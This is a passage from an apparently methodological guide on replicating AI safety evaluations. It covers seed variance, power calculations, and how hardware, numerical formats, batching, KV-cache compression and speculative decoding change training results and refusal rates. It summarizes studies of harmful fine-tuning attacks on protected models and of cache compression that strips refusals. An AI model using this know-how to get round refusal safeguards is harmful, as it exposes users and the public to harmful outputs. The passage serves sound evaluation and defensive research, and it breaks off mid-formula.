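*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which is not a safety study, reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for three training runs of the same recipe. The runs differed only in their seed, and the models did not sample their answers. The paper estimates that this spread is about twice the error from having only 1,000 test questions. It also suggests that the recipe occasionally fails outright, rather than producing scores scattered evenly around an average. Training only the first and third models would have made the recipe look very stable.

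Some recipes give similar scores from one training run to the next. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, reports a spread of 0.3 points over three training runs, about the same as the spread from sampling. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model, with five seeds on 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of the score was 0.07 points on one task and 18.2 on another, and the size of the training set explained little of the difference. A replicator therefore has to measure the spread for the recipe in question and can't rely on an estimate from another paper.

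Training runs with similar average scores can also behave differently. On one reading task, accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' runs varied by only 0.24 points, yet any two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Two safety-trained models can likewise have the same refusal rate but refuse different requests.

Fine-tuning seeds capture only part of the variation if the claim is about more than one base model. Chang and colleagues took 25 pretraining datasets, used three separately pretrained base models for each, and gave every base model the same safety training with two seeds. They then split the variance in how often the resulting 150 models complied with jailbreaks:

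| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Safety training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

A replicator who always starts from the same released base model sees only the variation from the safety training seed. That is enough for a claim about that base model, but a claim about the method in general needs several. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model per dataset, the ranking was the reverse of the one from the full averages in 23.4% of cases. Averaging over three base models lowered the standard error from 3.44 to 1.99 points.

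Rankings of attacks were even less stable. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs that differed in safety training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining run.

### RepNoise against BECON

A comparison of two safeguards shows how one seed can reverse a ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares RepNoise with the paper's own method, BECON, which has the same aim. BECON makes the loss on harmful examples nearly flat around the released weights, so an attacker's training has little slope to follow.

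The team attacked protected Llama 2 models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They then asked 699 malicious questions and reported the percentage of replies that a classifier flagged as harmful. To save computing time, they used one seed for the main comparison. RepNoise had the lower score in four settings, and the team reran the two with the widest margins using three seeds. After 20 epochs of attack, the scores were:

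| Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |

Lower scores are better. On the first seed RepNoise leads by almost 12 points, while on average BECON leads by 6.8. The standard error of the difference between the means is

√(14.84²/3 + 1.66²/3) ≈ 8.6

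The difference is smaller than its standard error, so the three runs don't reliably show which mean is higher. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the true difference extends from about 30 points in RepNoise's favour to 43 in BECON's. In the other setting, an attack with a higher learning rate, the means were almost equal, at 32.68 for RepNoise and 33.43 for BECON.

The team chose to rerun settings where RepNoise had done well on the first seed, and then kept that seed in the average. The average probably overstates RepNoise's performance, because results picked for being good are more likely to be lucky. The two new seeds alone give means of 40.6 and 24.6, a much wider gap in BECON's favour, but two runs per method are too few to be conclusive. A fairer check would use only new seeds and include settings where BECON had won.

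The evidence that RepNoise varies more is stronger than the evidence about the means, although choosing settings with an unusually low first score exaggerates the contrast. For a security claim, the worst run matters more than the average, as in the tests by Qi and colleagues. RepNoise's worst score here is 44.35, and BECON's is 27.47.

### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a team trains each method n times, and the scores have standard deviations s1 and s2. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((s1² + s2²)/n). A test at the 5% level, which finds a difference between equal methods in 5% of cases, requires the observed difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass this test 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true difference d must be about 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving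 for n gives

n = 7.85 × (s1² + s2²) / d²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For RepNoise and BECON at 20 epochs:

n = 7.85 × (14.84² + 1.66²) / 6.78² ≈ 38

The team would need about 38 runs of each method. Nguyen and colleagues report that protecting one model takes 2.6 hours with RepNoise and 5.7 hours with BECON, so 38 runs of each would take over 300 hours before any attacks. The team would need less time if most of the variation came from the attacks, because it could then attack the same protected models repeatedly. The paper doesn't specify which stages used new seeds.

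Equal numbers of runs are wasteful when one method's results vary much more than the other's. The most efficient split is proportional to the standard deviations, which here means about 42 runs of RepNoise and 5 of BECON. These 47 runs give the same statistical power as the 76 an equal split would need.

Halving the difference d quadruples n, the number of runs needed per method. Detecting the 2-point difference in the invented example at the start, where both standard deviations were also 2 points, would take 16 runs per method. Raising the power to 90% increases the constant in the formula from 7.85 to about 10.5. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used this stricter standard and found that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. The team could not run that many seeds in either case and concluded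 that single-run differences in accuracy at this scale are noise.

These answers depend heavily on the estimated standard deviations, and estimates from three runs are poor. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For the 4.4 points in the same paper, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7. RepNoise's true standard deviation could be as low as 7.7, which would reduce the requirement from 38 runs to 11. If it were 50, the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 100, the requirement would exceed 400. BECON's true standard deviation could be as high as 10, in which case five runs of BECON would be too few.

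A larger pilot lowers the upper limit of the interval to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs and 1.8 times with ten. For d, the team should use the smallest difference that would matter in practice, because a difference observed in three runs is unreliable. If the smallest difference that mattered were 10 points, the RepNoise comparison would need about 18 runs per method. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when n is small, so it is sensible to add one or two.

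### When the runs are too costly

Pairing by seed costs almost nothing. The team trains both methods with the same seed and analyses the difference within each pair. If a seed that helps one method also tends to help the other, part of the luck cancels:

variance of the difference = s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2

where r is the correlation between the paired scores. But r may be zero or negative, and then pairing doesn't help. RepNoise did best on the seed where BECON did worst, so pairing raises the standard error from 8.6 to 9.5. Three pairs are too few to estimate r well, but there is little reason to expect one seed to favour two different training procedures. Chang and colleagues also found that pretraining runs with the same initial weights, or the same data order, were no more alike in the jailbreaks that worked on them than runs that shared neither.

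Pairing by base model looks more promising. In the same study, two models trained from one base model failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Both models in each pair had the same kind of safety training, so pairing may help less when the methods differ.

Smaller models take less compute to train, which makes many more runs practical. Chang and colleagues worked with models of 1 billion weights for this reason, and they cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for a single pretraining run with 7 billion. Their main pattern also appeared at 150 and 300 million weights. But the ranking and spread of results on small models may not hold on large ones. In Fraser and colleagues' work, a higher temperature made Llama more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the larger Mistral. A sensible compromise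 is to run many seeds on a small model and a few on the large one, to check that the direction of the effect is the same.

When retraining would take too much compute, another substitute is to measure how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes. This requires only extra evaluations and shows whether the score is still changing when training stops. However, it can miss differences between runs. If a run has settled at an unusually low score, as one of the three in the low-resource language study may have done, its last checkpoints could have similar scores, with no sign that the run was unusual.

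A team with only a few runs can report every score, or at least the lowest and highest. Readers can then see the spread and the worst observed score without relying on a standard deviation calculated from three numbers. However, they may mistake the range for a limit on what further runs could score. If the runs are independent and follow the same distribution, a fourth run has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. After five runs, the chance that the next falls outside the range is one in three.

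The team can also make a weaker claim. The RepNoise results support the claim that its protection after 20 epochs of attack varied greatly with the seed, but not the claim that BECON protects better on average. Weaker claims are less useful for choosing a method, but they need fewer runs, and three may be enough for a large effect. When Nguyen and colleagues tested one component of BECON alone on another model, it lowered the harmful score by 10.9 to 26.6 points compared with ordinary safety training, depending on the dataset. The standard deviation over three seeds was at most 1.5 points, so the direction of that effect is reliable if the baseline varied about as little.

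## Training on different hardware and software

A replicator usually trains on different hardware and software from the original team. This changes the rounding in numerical calculations even if the seed, data and training code are the same, and after many steps the rounding differences can lead to a noticeably different model.

### One training step on two stacks

Each training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text. In the backward pass, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. The GPUs then combine their gradients, and the optimizer updates the weights.

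Every operation in these passes runs as a kernel, a small program for the GPU. Numerical libraries usually have several kernels for the same matrix multiplication. These kernels divide the matrices differently, so they add the products in different orders. The library chooses a kernel based on the chip and the size of the matrices. Some libraries also time several kernels and use the fastest, so two runs on the same machine may use different kernels.

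The order of additions can vary even within one kernel. In the backward pass of attention, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens, many groups of threads contribute to the same gradient. The fastest kernels let each group add its contribution as soon as it finishes, so the order changes from run to run. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same backward pass ten times on random inputs. The largest deviation in a gradient averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of attention, and was zero when the order was fixed. They note that most other operations either add in a fixed order already or need only a small change to do so.

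GPUs that process different parts of a batch also have to add their gradients together. They can pass partial sums around a ring or combine them in a tree, and the two methods add the gradients in different orders. The communication library chooses the method while the program runs, so a failed network card can change the result. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of ByteDance's training clusters, ran one training configuration on five network layouts and found different losses within 100 steps.

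The number of GPUs also affects training results. Splitting a layer over four GPUs instead of two means adding four partial sums instead of two, and the training framework may use different kernels for the smaller pieces. Zheng and colleagues compared the same job on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs. The losses differed more than they did between two 64-GPU jobs, one with a defective GPU and one without.

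The number format determines how large each rounding error is. After the leading digit, BF16 keeps 7 binary digits, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. Nvidia GPUs can also multiply FP32 matrices in a format called TF32, which keeps only 10, so a run set to FP32 may not have full FP32 precision. Alderete and colleagues turned TF32 off, and their software checks the setting in every run and stops if TF32 is on.

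A compiler may merge several operations into one and skip the rounding between them. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. Rounding after the multiplication turns 1.0201 into 1.02 and gives 0, while a merged instruction that rounds only at the end gives 0.0001. The compiler can also change the order in which numbers are added. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, cites a user's report of large differences between structures predicted with the same seed. The user had kept to one type of GPU but varied how the compiler carried out sums.

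### How a small difference grows

Suppose that two runs have the same weights except for a difference d in one direction. After one step of plain gradient descent, the difference is roughly

new difference = (1 − η × h) × d

Here η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The difference normally shrinks where the loss curves upwards (positive h) and grows where it curves downwards (negative h). If the difference grows by 1% per step, 1,000 steps multiply it by about 21,000, so 0.00000001 becomes 0.0002. Another 1,000 steps at that rate would take it past 4, although in practice the growth levels off once the runs have separated. Every step also adds new rounding errors.

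Common optimizers can enlarge a difference much faster. Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size, so in the first step almost every weight moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose rounding makes a gradient +0.000001 on one stack and −0.000001 on another. With a learning rate of 0.00002, Adam's first step moves the weight down by 0.00002 on the first stack and up by 0.00002 on the second, so the weights differ by 20 times as much as the gradients did.

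When Ma and colleagues pretrained copies of the same model on healthy machines and on machines with known faults, the losses stayed similar but the weights drifted apart. Faulty hardware caused those errors, but ordinary rounding differences can grow in the same way. Similar loss curves are therefore weak evidence that two hardware and software stacks have produced the same model.

### Making a run bitwise reproducible

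To repeat a training run exactly on the same hardware and software, a team has to fix the random choices and the order in which numbers are added. Zheng and colleagues describe how ByteDance does this in production, and most of the steps also apply to smaller runs.

| What to fix | How to fix it | Difference it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices and data order | Set all seeds before building the model, and save the random state and position in the data with each checkpoint | Different initial weights, dropout or order of examples |
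| Choice of kernel | Turn off automatic timing and selection, such as PyTorch's cuDNN benchmark mode | Different kernels in two runs |
| Order within a chip | Turn on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms and the attention library's deterministic mode | Sums that depend on which threads finish first |
| Order between chips | Fix the number of GPUs, the way they share the model, the communication algorithm and its number of channels | Sums that depend on the network or the cluster |
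| Versions | Pin the driver, compiler, libraries and training code | New kernels or newly compiled code |

The framework's settings do not stop every kernel's results from depending on the timing of threads. Some models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and ByteDance had to rewrite the kernels that route the tokens and collect the results. Its engineers also wrote their own versions of other kernels that still had this problem.

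These measures make the randomness in training repeatable. For example, the data is still shuffled, but into the same order each time.

The team should turn on deterministic mode before the run begins. ByteDance uses it for all production training because a run that started without it would not follow the same path when repeated in deterministic mode, as in the study by Alderete and colleagues.

The team can test the setup by training twice for 50 steps and comparing a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from all their bits. It should also stop a run halfway, resume it from a checkpoint and compare again, since a missing random state often shows up only then. One match does not prove that a stack is deterministic. Alderete and colleagues retrained one fully fine-tuned model with the same seed but without deterministic kernels. The retrained model gave exactly the same probabilities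 as the original on every test prompt, although training on their stack is not bitwise reproducible in general.

The guarantee of identical results normally ends when the type of chip changes. A deterministic kernel adds numbers in the same order every time on a given hardware and software stack, but no standard requires other stacks to use that order. A chip with more cores or a different memory layout works best with matrices split into different pieces, so its library uses a different kernel. A new library version can also change the kernel on the same chip.

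*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that combine partial sums in the same tree-shaped order on one GPU or several, so the results are bitwise identical however many GPUs share a layer. For chips from different makers to produce identical results, they would also have to round every basic operation in the same way.

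### What deterministic training costs

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% in ByteDance's production runs. Alderete and colleagues also found no overhead, but their result is weaker evidence because they trained each small model on one GPU, so there was no communication between chips to slow down.

Other measurements are less favourable. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library, could reduce the speed of the backward pass by 37.9%, because thread groups have to wait for one another to keep the order of additions fixed. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) cites a loss of speed of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4.

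These figures cover one operation, not a whole training step. A 37.9% loss of speed makes the operation take about 1.61 times as long. If it normally takes up 5% of the step, the step becomes 3% longer. If it takes up 20%, as it might with very long texts, the step becomes 12% longer. Safety fine-tuning often uses short conversations, so the slowdown is probably near 3%.

Even so, the 0.01% is hard to reconcile with the paper by Qiang and colleagues, some of whom also work at ByteDance. They rearranged the work so that thread groups spend less time waiting, which made a full layer of the network about 5% faster on average than with FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. They say this agrees with their experience on thousands of GPUs. The older deterministic kernel therefore slowed training noticeably. ByteDance may have been using faster kernels when Zheng and colleagues took their measurement,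 but their paper does not break down the step time by kernel.

Achanta avoids the waiting by converting each contribution to an integer before adding it. In the earlier example with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gave either 100 or 101, depending on the order. In tenths, the numbers are 1,000, 4 and 4, which add up to 1,008 in any order. The kernel has to set the size of the unit before it starts adding, so it first calculates an upper limit for the sum. On an Nvidia H100, Achanta measured a deterministic backward pass 1.05 times as fast as the best non-deterministic kernel. This is one author's test on one type of GPU, but it suggests that the slowdown comes from particular kernels and isn't an unavoidable result of determinism.

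A replicator can measure the slowdown by timing 100 steps in each mode. For most fine-tuning runs, even a 10% slowdown would add less time than a few days of searching for a bug that doesn't recur.

### When one program generates and another trains

Reinforcement learning has its own numerical problem, which can arise within a single run. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse harmful requests as well as to solve problems.

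Most systems generate the answers with one program and compute the gradients with another. Both load the same weights but use different kernels. The generator also produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole answer at once. As a result, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The number of prompts in a batch can also change these probabilities. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that processing a prompt alone rather than in a batch of 50 changed the most probable next token for 1.0% of prompts.

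*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a mismatch ratio for each token:

k = p / q

Here p is the trainer's probability for the token and q is the generator's. The standard method assumes that the model learns from its own answers, so k should be 1. When k isn't 1, the trainer is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model, which biases the gradient.

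Small differences compound because the ratios for all the tokens in an answer are multiplied together. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher for every token, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer is 1.001 to the power of 1,000, or about 2.7. The two probabilities can also differ greatly for a single token. In experiments with a model of 1.7 billion weights, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference between them. The largest differences, however, reached 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

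The mismatch can make a training run fail. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a test by the company Fireworks in which the trainer discarded about 45% of tokens because their probability ratios were too far from 1. The average reward collapsed around step 20. When the two programs gave identical probabilities, the trainer discarded no tokens and the run stayed stable.

#### Using FP16

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to BF16's low precision. BF16 has three fewer binary digits of precision than FP16, so its rounding steps are eight times as large. When the researchers switched both the training and inference programs to FP16, the mismatch over whole answers fell by a factor of about 24.

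They tested the effect on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could solve every problem at least occasionally, a good training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. They compared several versions of GRPO, a common algorithm that scores a group of answers to the same prompt against one another:

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
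|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% in two frameworks | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a correction for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% in two frameworks | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a correction for each answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow to learn |
| Simple policy gradient, weighted by the probability ratio | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The first two methods reached noticeably different accuracies in the two training frameworks. A team that moved its code from one to the other could have mistaken the difference for a failure to replicate.

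The format also affected how the algorithms compared. In BF16, whether training collapsed depended on the algorithm, but in FP16 the algorithms performed almost equally well. Ranking them using BF16 alone might have made one seem better at learning when it was mainly better at tolerating rounding errors. These experiments were on mathematics, but a comparison of safety training methods that use reinforcement learning could have the same problem.

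FP16 covers a much narrower range of numbers than BF16. Its largest value is about 66,000, and very small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this rounding, trainers usually multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterwards. Qi, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that values in very large models may still exceed the upper limit.

Raising only the generator's precision can also help. With the trainer still in BF16, generating in FP32 made training stable, but generation took nearly three times as long. Raising only the trainer's precision may not be enough. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a small model that failed to learn a simple task rewarding short answers with the trainer at its default FP32 setting.

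#### Matching every bit

The mismatch disappears if both programs perform identical arithmetic. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* showed this for a model of 1.7 billion weights by matching its generator to TorchTitan, a training framework. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a similar system for larger-scale use. The system uses matrix kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size, and after generating an answer it recomputes the probabilities the way the trainer does. The mismatch is exactly zero in supported configurations, but not every model is supported.

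Matching reduces speed somewhat because these kernels give up optimizations that depend on the batch. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes an update that includes bitwise agreement and made reinforcement learning six times as fast as in an earlier version of the same software. Most of the gain came from better compilation and batching, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agreement itself slows training.

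Other teams correct the gradient instead, by weighting tokens or answers based on the probability ratio. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes* describes such corrections as partial, since the two programs still compute different probabilities. A mismatch can remain even with identical kernels, because many systems keep all the GPUs busy by generating while the trainer updates the weights, so some answers come from an older version of the model. For this reason, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training method that tolerates the mismatch.

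The two programs can agree without making a run repeatable, because the random choices may differ in the next run even if both programs use the same kernels. A fully deterministic run can also have a large mismatch between the programs and collapse at the same step every time. A replicator who wants both agreement and repeatability has to test for each. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical training curves once generation was deterministic.

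### Repeatable but unrepresentative

The main argument for deterministic training is that it makes problems easier to diagnose. A bug in the code or a bad batch of data causes the same loss spike in every repeat, so a spike that changes between repeats suggests a hardware problem. Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training reduced debugging time at ByteDance by 70%. They don't explain how they measured the reduction, but some reduction is plausible because engineers can compare two runs step by step and find where they first differ.

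Exact repeats do not measure run-to-run variation. In one of the comparisons by Alderete and colleagues, a model trained with LoRA averaged 82.6% over 15 seeds, but three seeds scored between 77.7% and 80.7%. If a team had used only the worst seed in deterministic mode, every repeat would have given 77.7%, almost 5 points below the average. Alderete and colleagues also cite a simulation of comparisons with one run per method, in which about one in ten comparisons reported an improvement that didn't exist and three in four real improvements went undetected.

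Both arguments are right, and a team can act on both by training with several seeds and using deterministic mode for every run. Identical scores from repeated runs with one seed don't show that the method is stable.

Training several times with the same seed and deterministic mode off is still useful, because the spread in scores shows how much the numerical differences matter by themselves. If that spread is nearly as wide as the spread between seeds, a replicator can't expect to match a published score by using the same seed.

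### Whether the type of accelerator changes a ranking

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the type of accelerator changes how safety training methods rank. Such a test would train at least two methods on two types of accelerator, with several seeds for each pairing of method and accelerator.

The closest result is the *VectraYX-Nano* retraining described earlier, in which three versions of a model kept the same benchmark ranking on another type of GPU. But the seeds also changed, and the benchmark did not measure safety training.

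*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) offers indirect evidence from running a trained model with 1.7 billion parameters on two types of GPU. The generated tokens differed in about 58% of calls, but all nine conclusions that the team rechecked stayed the same, and no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. However, both GPUs had the same architecture, and training could enlarge the differences in ways that running a trained model does not.

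There is little reason to expect rounding alone to favour one safety method over another. Changing the chip should usually act like changing the seed, moving individual scores but not the average. A consistent shift is more likely when something else changes with the chip, such as the default number format or, if the second chip has less memory, the batch size. In the reinforcement learning results, a change of format affected some methods far more than others.

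A direct test would take many runs because it has to detect a change in the gap between two methods. If every score has standard deviation s and each of the four combinations of method and chip has n runs, the variance of that change is 4s²/n, twice the variance of the gap on one chip. In the invented example with a gap of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2, comparing the methods on one chip took 16 runs each, or 32 in total. Detecting whether the gap disappears on the other chip would take about 32 runs per combination, or 128 in total.

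A team that can't afford this and has to use two types of chip can assign runs by seed, as Alderete and colleagues did with their rented machines, so that both methods train on the same type for each seed. The average difference between the methods is then a fair comparison for that mix of chips, and the team would still see if the difference changed a lot from one type to the other.

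## Measuring safety on a different serving system

Two teams can measure different safety scores for the same model weights if they generate the answers on different serving systems, the hardware and software that run a trained model. This can happen even at temperature 0, because rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is selected.

### Why answers change at temperature 0

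A server usually processes several prompts together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many requests arrive at about the same time. Many kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

Suppose a model has received a harmful request. The two leading candidates for its first token are "Sure" and "I", the start of "I can't help with that". The model computes a score for each candidate by adding up many products, then picks the one with the higher score. "Sure" scores 4.18. The sum for "I" has eight terms, 4.17 followed by seven terms of 0.004. The machine keeps three significant digits.

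When the prompt is alone on the server, the kernel splits the sum into two halves to keep more of the chip busy. The first half stays at 4.17, because rounding removes each 0.004. The second half is 0.016, so the total is 4.186, which rounds to 4.19:

(4.17 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004) + (0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004) = 4.19

The model picks "I" and refuses. In a large batch the chip is already busy, so the kernel adds the eight terms from left to right. Rounding now removes every 0.004, the total stays at 4.17, and the model picks "Sure".

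After "Sure", the most probable continuation may be the instructions the user asked for, so one changed token can redirect the whole answer.

Small numerical differences change which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied. With only two candidates, a score difference of 0.01 corresponds to probabilities of about 50.2% and 49.8%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when a prompt shares a batch with different prompts, using four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on three types of Nvidia GPU and one Huawei chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less, and the pattern was similar for every model. A model that is almost certain to refuse should therefore keep refusing on another server. The test used general knowledge questions, so it doesn't show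 how often harmful requests lead to a close choice.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that answers vary mostly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it (quoted in Willison, 2025). The post argues that a common explanation, that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete, since a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets the same bits every time. Varying batch sizes cause the same problem on servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips.

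A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each prompt in the same order, whatever the batch size. In the example, it would either always split the eight terms or never split them. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for the operations that add up many numbers, including matrix multiplication and attention. It used them to run the model Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM, a widely used serving program. LMSYS built on this work for SGLang, another serving program.

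The kernels are slower. One task took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that the kernels slow every request, even if only a few need repeatable answers. Turning off batching would also work, but they note that it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle. For a safety test with a few hundred prompts, taking 60% longer is usually acceptable.

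As with deterministic training, the guarantee covers only one hardware and software stack, so two serving systems with batch-invariant kernels can still disagree.

### Tests of refusal behaviour

#### Batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes refusals at temperature 0. The first experiment collected 31,410 scored answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, using batches of up to 32 prompts. The label changed for 0.51% of answers to safety prompts and 0.14% of answers to ordinary questions, which suggested that refusals were unusually fragile.

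Closer checks weakened that conclusion. A program had assigned the labels by matching text patterns. When Kadadekar read 63 of the answers whose labels had changed, only 17 showed a real change in behaviour, and many of the others were refusals worded differently. This lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%. A larger experiment with 15 models and 127,224 records found that safety labels changed about as often as other labels. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39% depending on the model, and it was highest in the models whose wording changed most often.

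Another experiment varied the other prompts in the batch and found no overall effect on safety. However, it could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that the prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips in this experiment, 28 were in the unsafe direction.

On an Nvidia H100, Kadadekar then reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed earlier. With vLLM's ordinary kernels, 22 labels changed. No labels or answer text changed with batch-invariant kernels, which is good evidence that the order of arithmetic caused the changes on that system. The test can't measure how common such changes are, because Kadadekar chose prompts whose labels had already changed. Kadadekar also worked alone, mostly with small models, and nobody else checked the 63 answers.

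*The Instability of Safety* reports much higher rates. Its author ran 876 harmful prompts five times each at temperature 0, and between 4.9% and 12.0% of them flipped (received more than one label), depending on the model. Part of the gap comes from the method. Five runs give each prompt more chances to flip, and the labels included "partial" as well as "refuse" and "comply", so a small change in tone could count as a flip. The model that judged the answers was also inconsistent, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 flips in one of the tested models. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same number of runs, the same labels and the same judge.

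#### Compressed key-value caches

As a model generates text, it keeps attention data for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the data. Servers often compress this cache by storing it with fewer bits, which saves memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of this compression on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using 1,894 prompts from five test sets. They left the weights unchanged and counted how many requests each model refused with a 16-bit cache but fulfilled with a compressed one. A classifier that agreed well with human readers judged the answers.

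| Model | Bits per stored number | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% |

Compression had almost no effect on some models until it reached a threshold, which differed between models. The loss in Mistral would be easy to miss because its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Qwen's failure was more general. At 6 bits, its perplexity was already 1,803 times the normal value, and it had lost most of its ability to follow instructions.

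Most of these tests simulated the compression. On a real vLLM server, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% in the simulation. A replicator therefore needs a more precise description than "8-bit cache".

A 4-bit cache hardly changes Llama's score but makes Mistral look much less safe. If two training methods produced models that differed this much in their sensitivity to compression, compressing the cache could reverse the methods' ranking. Xu and colleagues compared models from different developers, so they didn't test whether safety training alone can cause such a difference.

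#### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. With strict checking at temperature 0, the large model accepts a token only if it would have chosen the same one, so the draft model should affect only the speed. Rounding can still change the answer, because checking several tokens together changes the arithmetic.

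*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared answers with and without a draft model on 953 prompts, using three pairs of small models. Of 2,859 pairs of answers, 2,592 were identical. The safety label changed in 10 of the other 267. On a standard set of harmful requests, the larger model in each pair had exactly the same refusal rate with and without the draft model.

In a harder test, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. By itself, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft model. When the same large model checked its proposals, all 4,006 final answers were identical to those the large model gave with the normal draft model.

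The number format had more effect than the draft. Switching from FP16 to BF16 left only 36% to 53% of the answers identical, though no safety score moved by more than 2.7 points.

These null results are believable because they are what the algorithm should produce, but the evidence is limited to one version of vLLM and two model families. For each pair of models, the main test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 to 8 points. The 120 jailbreak prompts were Kadadekar's own, and the later experiments, including the one with the harmful draft, were scored only by text matching. The paper's claim that scores in the two number formats are equivalent to within 3 points seems too strong, because the 2.7-point change occurred on the set of only 120 prompts.

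### Flips and averages

Many prompts can flip without changing the average score, if about as many flip in one direction as in the other. Suppose a team puts 440 harmful requests to the same model on two serving systems:

| | Second system: refuses | Second system: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system: refuses | 350 | 20 | 370 |
| First system: complies | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 370 | 70 | 440 |

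The model complies with 70 requests (15.9%) on each system, but 40 answers differ between the two, a flip rate of 9.1%. A team would see no difference if it compared only the averages, but might conclude that the second system is less safe if it reported only the flip rate.

The average depends on the difference between the two kinds of flip. If b prompts change from refusal to compliance and c change the other way, out of N prompts, then

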